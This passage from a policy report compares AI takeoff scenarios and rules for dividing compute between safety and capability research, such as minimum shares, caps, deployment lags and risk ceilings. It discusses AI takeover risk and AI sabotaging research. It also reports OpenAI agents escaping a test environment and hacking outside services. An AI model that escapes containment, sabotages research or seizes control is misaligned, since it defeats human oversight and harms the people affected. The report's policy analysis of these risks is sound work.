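Developers could move safety researchers' chips to capabilities research, so a high safety share gives less lasting protection if nothing prevents this. The ability to destroy new chips is meant to deal with this danger, but this depends on it working and on each government being willing to use it. *Additional research for Plan A* also suggests a version that restricts the supply of compute instead of algorithms, which might be easier to enforce. One reader thought such limits could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. But they would also leave safety researchers with fewer chips, which would matter most for work that needs large experiments.

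Another reader objected to publishing research, because a much more efficient training method could let people build superintelligence on modest hardware. This reader wanted to restrict the spread of technical knowledge and punish people who shared it. One of the authors replied that the plan already tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and companies' safety claims. He was open to stricter rules if governments would adopt them and could reduce the harm the rules caused. The disagreement is partly about whether safety research gains more from openness than capability research does.

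### Greenblatt's four plans

Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (October 2025) is less a story than a set of starting conditions. Greenblatt asks what would be possible with different amounts of political will:

- Plan A needs a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race. It allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years and very large investments in safety and security.
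- Plan B needs the US government to treat a longer American lead as a top national-security priority. This gives developers one to three years to reduce the risk of misalignment.
- Plan C depends on a leading company that is willing to spend much of its own lead on safety, without much help from government. The lead is two to nine months.
- Plan D applies when the leading company doesn't take misalignment very seriously. Between 10 and 30 people inside it do, and they get about 3% of its compute for well-chosen safety work.

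His estimate of the risk of AI takeover rises as political will falls, from less than 10% in Plan A to a little under half in Plan D.

OpenBrain starts out close to Plan D, with ten alignment researchers and 3% of internal compute. In the slowdown ending, the government steps in and OpenBrain moves towards Plan B. Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. That scenario describes a version of his Plan A in much more detail.

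The amount of safety labour in these plans depends on both the time available and the share of AI labour spent on safety. Suppose a company has a constant supply of AI labour. If it follows Plan C and spends half of that labour on safety for six months of its lead, safety gets the equivalent of three months of the company's whole AI workforce. Under Plan D, a 3% share for a full year gives safety about 11 days. In this example, Plan C therefore supplies about eight times as much safety labour in half the time.

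### An earlier call for a large share

Before these scenarios existed, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) argued for redirecting AI labour. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, expected automated researchers to compress about ten years of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He wanted AI companies to be willing, if necessary, to commit a large fraction of their compute during that period to automated alignment research instead of speeding up capabilities.

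Aschenbrenner also thought a comfortable lead over rivals would let a developer use part of that lead for safety. This is the main idea of Greenblatt's Plan C, but Aschenbrenner expected the US government to become closely involved as AI neared superintelligence. The "large fraction" he argued companies should commit is much more than the 3% that Dean later forecast they would.

### The scenarios compared

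| Scenario | Length of crunch time | Safety share or headcount | Who decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | A year or less | A large fraction of compute, if necessary | AI companies, then a US government project | Left open |
| *AI 2027*, race | 9 months | 3% of internal compute; 10 alignment researchers | A committee of company leaders and officials | AI takeover |
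| *AI 2027*, slowdown | 13 months | More than 3%; about 50 alignment researchers, then hundreds | The same committee | People keep control, but a small group holds most of the power |
| Greenblatt's Plan A | About 10 years | Very large investment | Governments, by international agreement | Under 10% risk of takeover |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | 1–3 years for safety work | Depends on how developers use the time | The US government and AI companies | Risk between those of Plans A and D |
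| Greenblatt's Plan C | 2–9 months of lead to draw on | Much of the lead | The leading company | Risk between those of Plans A and D |
| Greenblatt's Plan D | No deliberate slowdown | About 3% of compute; 10–30 people | The leading company, with safety staff bargaining for resources | A little under half |
| *AI 2040* | About 10 years | Researchers in many companies and countries, using published methods | The US and Chinese governments | Superintelligence in 2040, after a decade of alignment work |

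The durations for *AI 2027* cover the period from full coding automation to superintelligence. Greenblatt's figures for Plans B and C cover only the time gained for safety, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

### What the authors calculated and what they chose

Dean calls the compute supplement's forecasts of chip production and of each company's share of the chips "uncertain but informed". He calls the split within a company, including alignment's 3%, only "a best guess". The monitoring figures show how rough that split is. Dean's rule is to give monitoring one twentieth of the compute used for customers and AI researchers combined. That would be about 1% of all compute in late 2027, but the table gives 4%.

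The number of AI copies depends on a calculation about the memory and speed of future chips and on Dean's guess that 6% of compute runs AI researchers. He keeps this share low because more copies would leave too little compute for experiments, which use 35% by late 2027. If he is right, safety teams would soon need experiment compute more than extra copies.

The AI Futures Project based its milestone dates and research speeds on separate forecasts. It thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than in the scenario. At those extremes, the nine months in the race ending would become less than two months or almost four years. The earlier calculations suggest that a developer would need a very different safety share in each case.

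The authors chose the staffing of the inner circle, the votes and the results of the alignment research. They based the staffing on how few people worked on aligning superhuman AI at the time. They wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome. They then looked for a hopeful ending from roughly the same starting point and found this harder to write. They say the published version makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. Its success is therefore not evidence that 50 researchers, or even several hundred, would be enough.

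Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk are also personal judgments. *AI 2040* treats 2040 as a target and gives 2030 as the date for superintelligence if nobody intervenes.

### How the dates have moved

When they published *AI 2027*, the authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo's median for the rapid acceleration of AI progress had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year and because changing the scenario would have been a nuisance.

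In July 2025, the team revised its median forecast for full coding automation to a date about a year and a half later. In December, it corrected a graph that had not shown a real run of its model. By November 2026, its forecasts had moved earlier again. The 2030 date in *AI 2040* predates that change, so governments may have less time to reach the agreement than the scenario allows.

### Scenarios as evidence

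Each event added to a scenario makes the whole sequence less probable, even if it makes the story easier to believe. The AI Futures Project accepts that *AI 2027* shows only one of many possible futures, and compares the task to predicting how a third world war would go. But it says that writing out each step made the team notice questions and connections it had missed. *AI 2027* also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

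Other people can also check concrete predictions later. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, credits the team with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. The team's own assessment found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. This record is some reason to take the team's capability forecasts seriously, but it is little evidence of whether alignment would succeed, because nobody has yet tested that part of the scenario. The team compares predicting the strategy of superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

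Readers also disagree about whom these scenarios can persuade. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* thought much of the scenario was too strange for politicians. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz expects that most people who discuss it will never read it. He thinks they will mainly remember that it calls for slowing AI, making a deal with China, monitoring compute and threatening to destroy chips if the deal fails, and that events still move very fast. None of these points concerns how much labour goes to safety.

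Kokotajlo defends scenarios as a way to test policies, which he calls "scenario scrutiny". He thinks anyone who proposes a policy should write out in detail how events could go if governments adopted it, and see where the policy fails. He discussed this method and Davidson's criticism on a podcast listed in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*. By then, he had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt *Plan A*.

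The AI Futures Project has also invited its critics to write their own scenarios. It would like Anthropic and OpenAI, whose plans it thinks resemble the slowdown ending, to publish even ten pages on what they are aiming for. To write a useful version, a company would have to state how many of its AI researchers would work on safety at each stage, what the others would do and who could change the split.

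## Rules that would set a minimum share for safety

Governments could set the split by law, so that a company that did more safety work would not fall behind rivals that did less. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a way to do this in *How to pace the US frontier*, which is also the source of most of the danger figures in Gan's model.

### Two minimum shares

The proposal begins with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which regulators could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group regards the pause as a stopgap. Companies could then resume training under two rules:

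- At least 70% of a company's compute must serve outside customers.
- At least 25% must go to safety research whose results the company publishes, or to safety nonprofits.

This leaves at most 5% for capability research, including training runs, experiments and the AI researcher copies that work on them. The numbers are examples, and regulators would adjust them as they measured how fast AI was improving.

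The customer minimum lets companies keep earning revenue from chips they can no longer use for research. But a company could exploit it by training its next model on customers' conversations, or by paying an outside firm to generate training data with its current model. The compute used to produce those conversations or that data would count as customer service even though it advanced capabilities. Companies would therefore have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data, and auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check that they complied.

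A 70% share would be a drastic change for some companies. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, though the rule might also count free use of Claude.

### Why companies would have to publish the safety work

A rule requiring safety research would work only if regulators could recognise such research. Companies know far more than regulators about what an experiment is for, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capabilities. Auditors would therefore check whether the company has published the work, which is easier to verify. A company would have little reason to use the compute reserved for safety on capability research, because it would pay the whole cost and all its competitors would share the benefits once the work was published.

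Requiring companies to publish their safety research would make the rule easier to enforce, but it could also make the research less useful. Safety experiments are more relevant to a company's systems when they use its real training code and newest methods, and a company that had to publish everything would keep those out of its experiments.

The AI Futures Project is unsure how to strike this balance, so it would phase the rule in:

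1. Companies start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that regulators could accept the result even if all of it advanced capabilities.
2. They publish the results of every job they run on this compute. They also publish the code, apart from exceptions that regulators have approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture.
3. Safety researchers can ask outside auditors to let them keep more secret in particular cases. The auditors see the full records and make sure that companies publish any capability advance.
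4. Regulators adjust the rules until the work produces safety progress without much capability progress. They then raise the minimum to perhaps 25%.

The group also considers letting companies keep the research private. This would avoid leaks, but auditors would then have to make the judgments that publication is meant to replace. They would have to confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using the findings in its own frontier models.

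The group wants companies and the government to try a safety minimum of 5–20% right away. Anthropic's figures from July 2026 suggest that safety used about 3–4% of its total compute, so even a 5% minimum might require a little more than that.

### How much the minimums would slow takeoff

The AI Futures Project modelled the two minimums as starting when the Automated Coder arrives. It assumed that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective capability share is 10%.

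The table uses Gan's equations for the takeoff period to estimate roughly how long takeoff would then last at several effective capability shares. The last two rows show what could go wrong.

| Case | Effective capability share | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 18 months |
| 70% for customers and 5% for safety | 25% | 22 months |
| 70% for customers and 25% for safety, with no overlap | 5% | 33 months |
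| The same, with the overlap that the AI Futures Project assumes | 10% | 28 months |
| The same, with another 6% of compute hidden from auditors | 16% | 25 months |
| All of the safety compute advances capabilities | 30% | 21 months |

The 5% starting minimum would slow takeoff by only about four months, even if the customer minimum already applied. Raising it to 25% would add another six months of delay, given the assumed overlap, because the extra safety compute has to come out of capability research. In Gan's racing model, companies forced to do more safety work respond by speeding up, but here the customer minimum would leave them no compute to do so.

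The 6% in the table is the auditing error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve. It matters much more under this rule than under a looser one, because a company allowed only 5% for capability research could more than double that share by hiding another 6%.

At first, customers would gain from the change. In Gan's formula, services grow with the square root of compute, so raising customers' share from 45% to 70% gives them about 25% more services. But they would wait longer for better models. If the safety work didn't advance capabilities, their services would fall below those on the full-speed path after about 11 months and be less than half as large by month 18. Whether people count that as a loss depends partly on how likely they think the faster path was to end in catastrophe.

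### A cap on capabilities instead of a minimum for safety

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed limiting capability research directly and letting companies choose what to do with the rest. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the year to agree on something more durable.

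In Dean and Larsen's example of a cap on capability research, a company cuts that research from 64% of its compute to about 20%. Customers' share rises to 51%, and the share for research that doesn't advance capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. The cap doesn't guarantee the increase in non-capability research, because a company could give all the freed compute to customers. Auditors would also have to classify research, and Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities as capability work.

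To enforce the cap, companies would log every job on their chips, classify the jobs using AI and people, and publish the totals for outsiders to verify. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every rule for slowing AI needs this kind of disclosure, even rules that don't mention compute. Otherwise a company could follow the rule on the chips that auditors watch and break it on the others.

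### Research with older models only

Another option in the August proposal is to let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most when AI was improving fastest, since a nine-month-old model would then be much weaker than the newest one. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly might accept the rule, because they would expect it to have little effect.

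The rule would delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or align its successor to itself. The public would probably also get each model before the company used it for research, so society would have more time to respond.

Anthropic's chief executive supports a shorter version. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a legal speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without people involved. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes his proposal to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, a period an agency could lengthen. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait.

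Both estimates of the effect come from the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland finds that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and top-expert-dominating AI by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. That is more than twice as long as the wait, but still short, because research continues with a model that is only slightly worse.

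In Gan's model, the rule would need a 21-month lag to delay any milestone by a full year, so a nine-month lag would delay each by less than a year.

The rule doesn't set a minimum share for safety, and it could slow safety research too. Safety teams would have to use older models unless regulators exempted them, and an exemption would give companies a reason to describe capability research as safety work. The AI Futures Project suggests combining the rule with a minimum share of compute for published safety research, and banning safety research on the rest. Auditors could then treat any research done on the remaining compute as capability research.

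In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, rate a cap on capability compute as about as good as an old-model rule or slightly better. They would use both if politics were no obstacle, because the cap slows progress immediately and the old-model rule has more effect later.

### A cap on monthly risk

The last option in the August proposal limits risk directly. Several independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period. The government would average their estimates and might require each company to stay below a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this limit is high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

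A company could meet this cap by doing more safety work, choosing a safer design or slowing down. The group thought in August that a well-run version would be the best of its four options. But it warned that a cap on near-term risk may give companies too little reason to do alignment research whose benefits come much later, which is the kind a minimum share would protect.

By November, some people close to the project were arguing that it was too early to rely on such assessments. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the group's blog, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while companies pressed them to approve, so they might approve dangerous work. Westover also compares waiting for a bad assessment to driving towards a cliff and braking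 only at the edge.

For now, Westover would prefer a six-month lag on the models used for research, or a limit on compute for AI research, such as 10% of what a company was using at the end of 2026. That limit is a fixed amount, so it would become a smaller share of the company's compute as the company grew. If total compute doubled every six months, the limit would be 2.5% of the total after a year.

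### Whether a risk cap and a deadline can both hold

A government that worries about foreign rivals might promise both to keep risk below a cap and to delay AI by no more than a year. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out when it could keep both promises, which depends on how much safety research reduces risk.

Gan's main example caps the combined danger from three companies at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% per company. Without any safety research, the last model of the takeoff period would be about 57 times too dangerous for this cap. Safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even if a developer used all of its compute for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan inferred from the AI Futures Project's figures. If *a* is actual productivity as a fraction of that figure, the takeoff period must last at least

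$$T \ge \frac{17.2\ \text{months}}{a}$$

The deadline allows 30 months, with 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. If the productivity of safety research is less than 57% of Gan's figure, no rule would make it possible to keep both promises.

Meeting this condition isn't enough, because the developer also has to build the more capable models. Gan's solution is for the developer to stop capability research for a year and give all its compute to safety. By the end of that year it has four times as many chips, so one eighth of its compute equals half of what it had at the start. It uses that eighth to follow the full-speed path a year late and gives the rest to safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan's figure. Between 57% and 69%, he can't say whether any rule would work.

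The price falls as the evidence on productivity improves:

| Lowest productivity the regulator must plan for | Months of safety research first | Compute for safety afterwards | Services lost over five years | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% of Gan's figure | 12 | 87.5% | 13% | 8% |
| 100% of Gan's figure | 7.5 | 40.1% | 4.1% | 8% |

The five-year losses look modest because customers get full service again once the takeoff period ends. Under the first plan, they get nothing for the first 30 months, while under the second they lose about half of their services over two years. Few companies could survive 30 months without customers, so the first plan would probably need public money.

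These calculations also assume that early safety knowledge protects against later models. If half of that knowledge loses its value during takeoff, the developer can keep both promises this way only if safety research is more productive than Gan's figure.

A minimum share for safety research fixes how fast AI advances, but the risk still depends on how productive that research turns out to be. If a rule caps the risk instead, the length of the delay depends on that productivity. In Gan's example, a developer that slows down just enough to meet the cap must delay by 12 months if safety research is as productive as he estimates, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

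Gan also compares the rules in ten versions of the model with different assumptions about safety research and later danger. He adjusts each rule so that it uses about a year of delay at the productivity he inferred.

| Rule | Smallest benefit or largest harm | Largest benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares, with 25% for safety and 7.7% left for capabilities | Risk falls by 15 points | Risk falls by 71 points |
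| A pause that gives research compute to safety | Risk falls by 21 points | Risk falls by 68 points |
| Research with older models only | Risk rises by 12 points | Risk falls by 36 points |
| Cap on monthly danger | Risk rises by 24 points | Risk falls by 74 points |

Minimum shares do well here because they move a lot of compute to safety from the beginning, while the old-model rule moves none. The ranking is therefore some reason to combine a speed limit with a required safety share. It is also a reason to prefer minimum shares when the regulator doesn't know which version is true, provided that safety research works at all.

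### Compute prices and subsidies

A government could also change what companies pay for compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that divide their spending between safety, which makes a disaster less likely, and performance, which helps them win. It then calculates how each competitor's choice, given what the others do, changes with the price of compute.

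Subsidising a competitor often makes everyone safer if it cares much more about safety than the others, but can often make things worse if it cares only somewhat more. One possible reason is that the recipient spends part of the money on performance, and its rivals then cut safety to keep up. The same problem arises when the government supports a competitor that is only somewhat more productive.

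Giving a company cheap chips because it has a better reputation for safety is risky, since the company could use them for anything. A subsidy for published safety research would be harder to divert, but a company could still use it for safety work it would have paid for anyway. If the company was already giving safety 5% of its compute and the government paid for that 5%, it could move the chips it had been using for safety to capability research without reducing its reported safety share. A subsidy therefore works better with a minimum share for safety, or if it pays only for safety research beyond what the company already does.

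### What companies and officials have supported

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. According to Axios, it came a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. More than 1,200 people signed the letter, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter does not ask for any particular division of compute.

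*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) connects slowing down with safety research more directly. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps: independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

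His November essay outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, the waiting period and broader measures to pace development. None of these sets a minimum share for safety. A company could obey the waiting period and still use only 1% of its compute for safety. Gould and Bostock point out that the estimated delays from the waiting period are also much shorter than the year or two he hopes to gain.

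The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 supports steps similar to Amodei's evaluators, but it does not specify how much compute should go to safety research either.

The think tank IFP's proposal is closer to a safety share. IFP would identify the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff either to serving customers and developing new applications or to safety research and society's defences. The AI Futures Project's two minimums cover much the same uses, but IFP gives no percentages. For now, it recommends preparation, including at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre and a law requiring companies to be open about automated research.

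A binding minimum would probably need a new law from Congress. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog points out that no existing statute mentions compute allocation or limits on AI capability. Without a new law, the government would have to rely on the Defense Production Act or on emergency economic powers, and nobody has used either to slow a technology. The Supreme Court has also recently read the emergency powers narrowly, ruling 6–3 that they do not allow peacetime tariffs.

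### Foreign rivals

The most common argument against one country slowing down is that another will take the lead. Amodei opposes a pause partly for this reason. The AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would also slow the Chinese companies that learn from it. If China still came close, the United States could speed up again. American companies could also use the time to improve their security, since racing ahead achieves little if China can steal the result.

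Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage that matters more as AI does more of the work. At that ratio, if American companies gave 5% of their compute to capability research and Chinese companies gave 50%, they would use almost the same amount. This comparison overstates the American advantage, because American compute is divided among competing companies, and Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its own. The advantage could also shrink if export controls on chips failed.

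Lifland thinks a lead of this kind would allow a temporary slowdown but not a safe path to superintelligence, which he expects to take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an agreement with China. If the lead lasts only about a year, a minimum share for safety in one country has to produce most of its benefit within that year, which is a reason to have the rule, the auditors and the research projects ready before crunch time begins.

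### Who sets the numbers

Some critics fear that the companies will write the rules themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is winning that competition and questions whether the industry should police itself. Rules that slow every company could protect the current leader.

Under a risk cap, officials could punish a company they disliked by judging it more dangerous than its rivals. Fixed percentages offer some protection against this. The AI Futures Project argues that they apply equally to every frontier company, and that outsiders could more easily catch a government ignoring a breach than catch it influencing a risk assessment.

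Limiting every company to the same percentage would still leave larger companies with more compute for capability research. If one company has four times as many chips as another, a 5% limit allows it four times as much. An absolute limit would treat them more alike, but it would require the larger company, which would have the most influence over the law, to give up a greater share.
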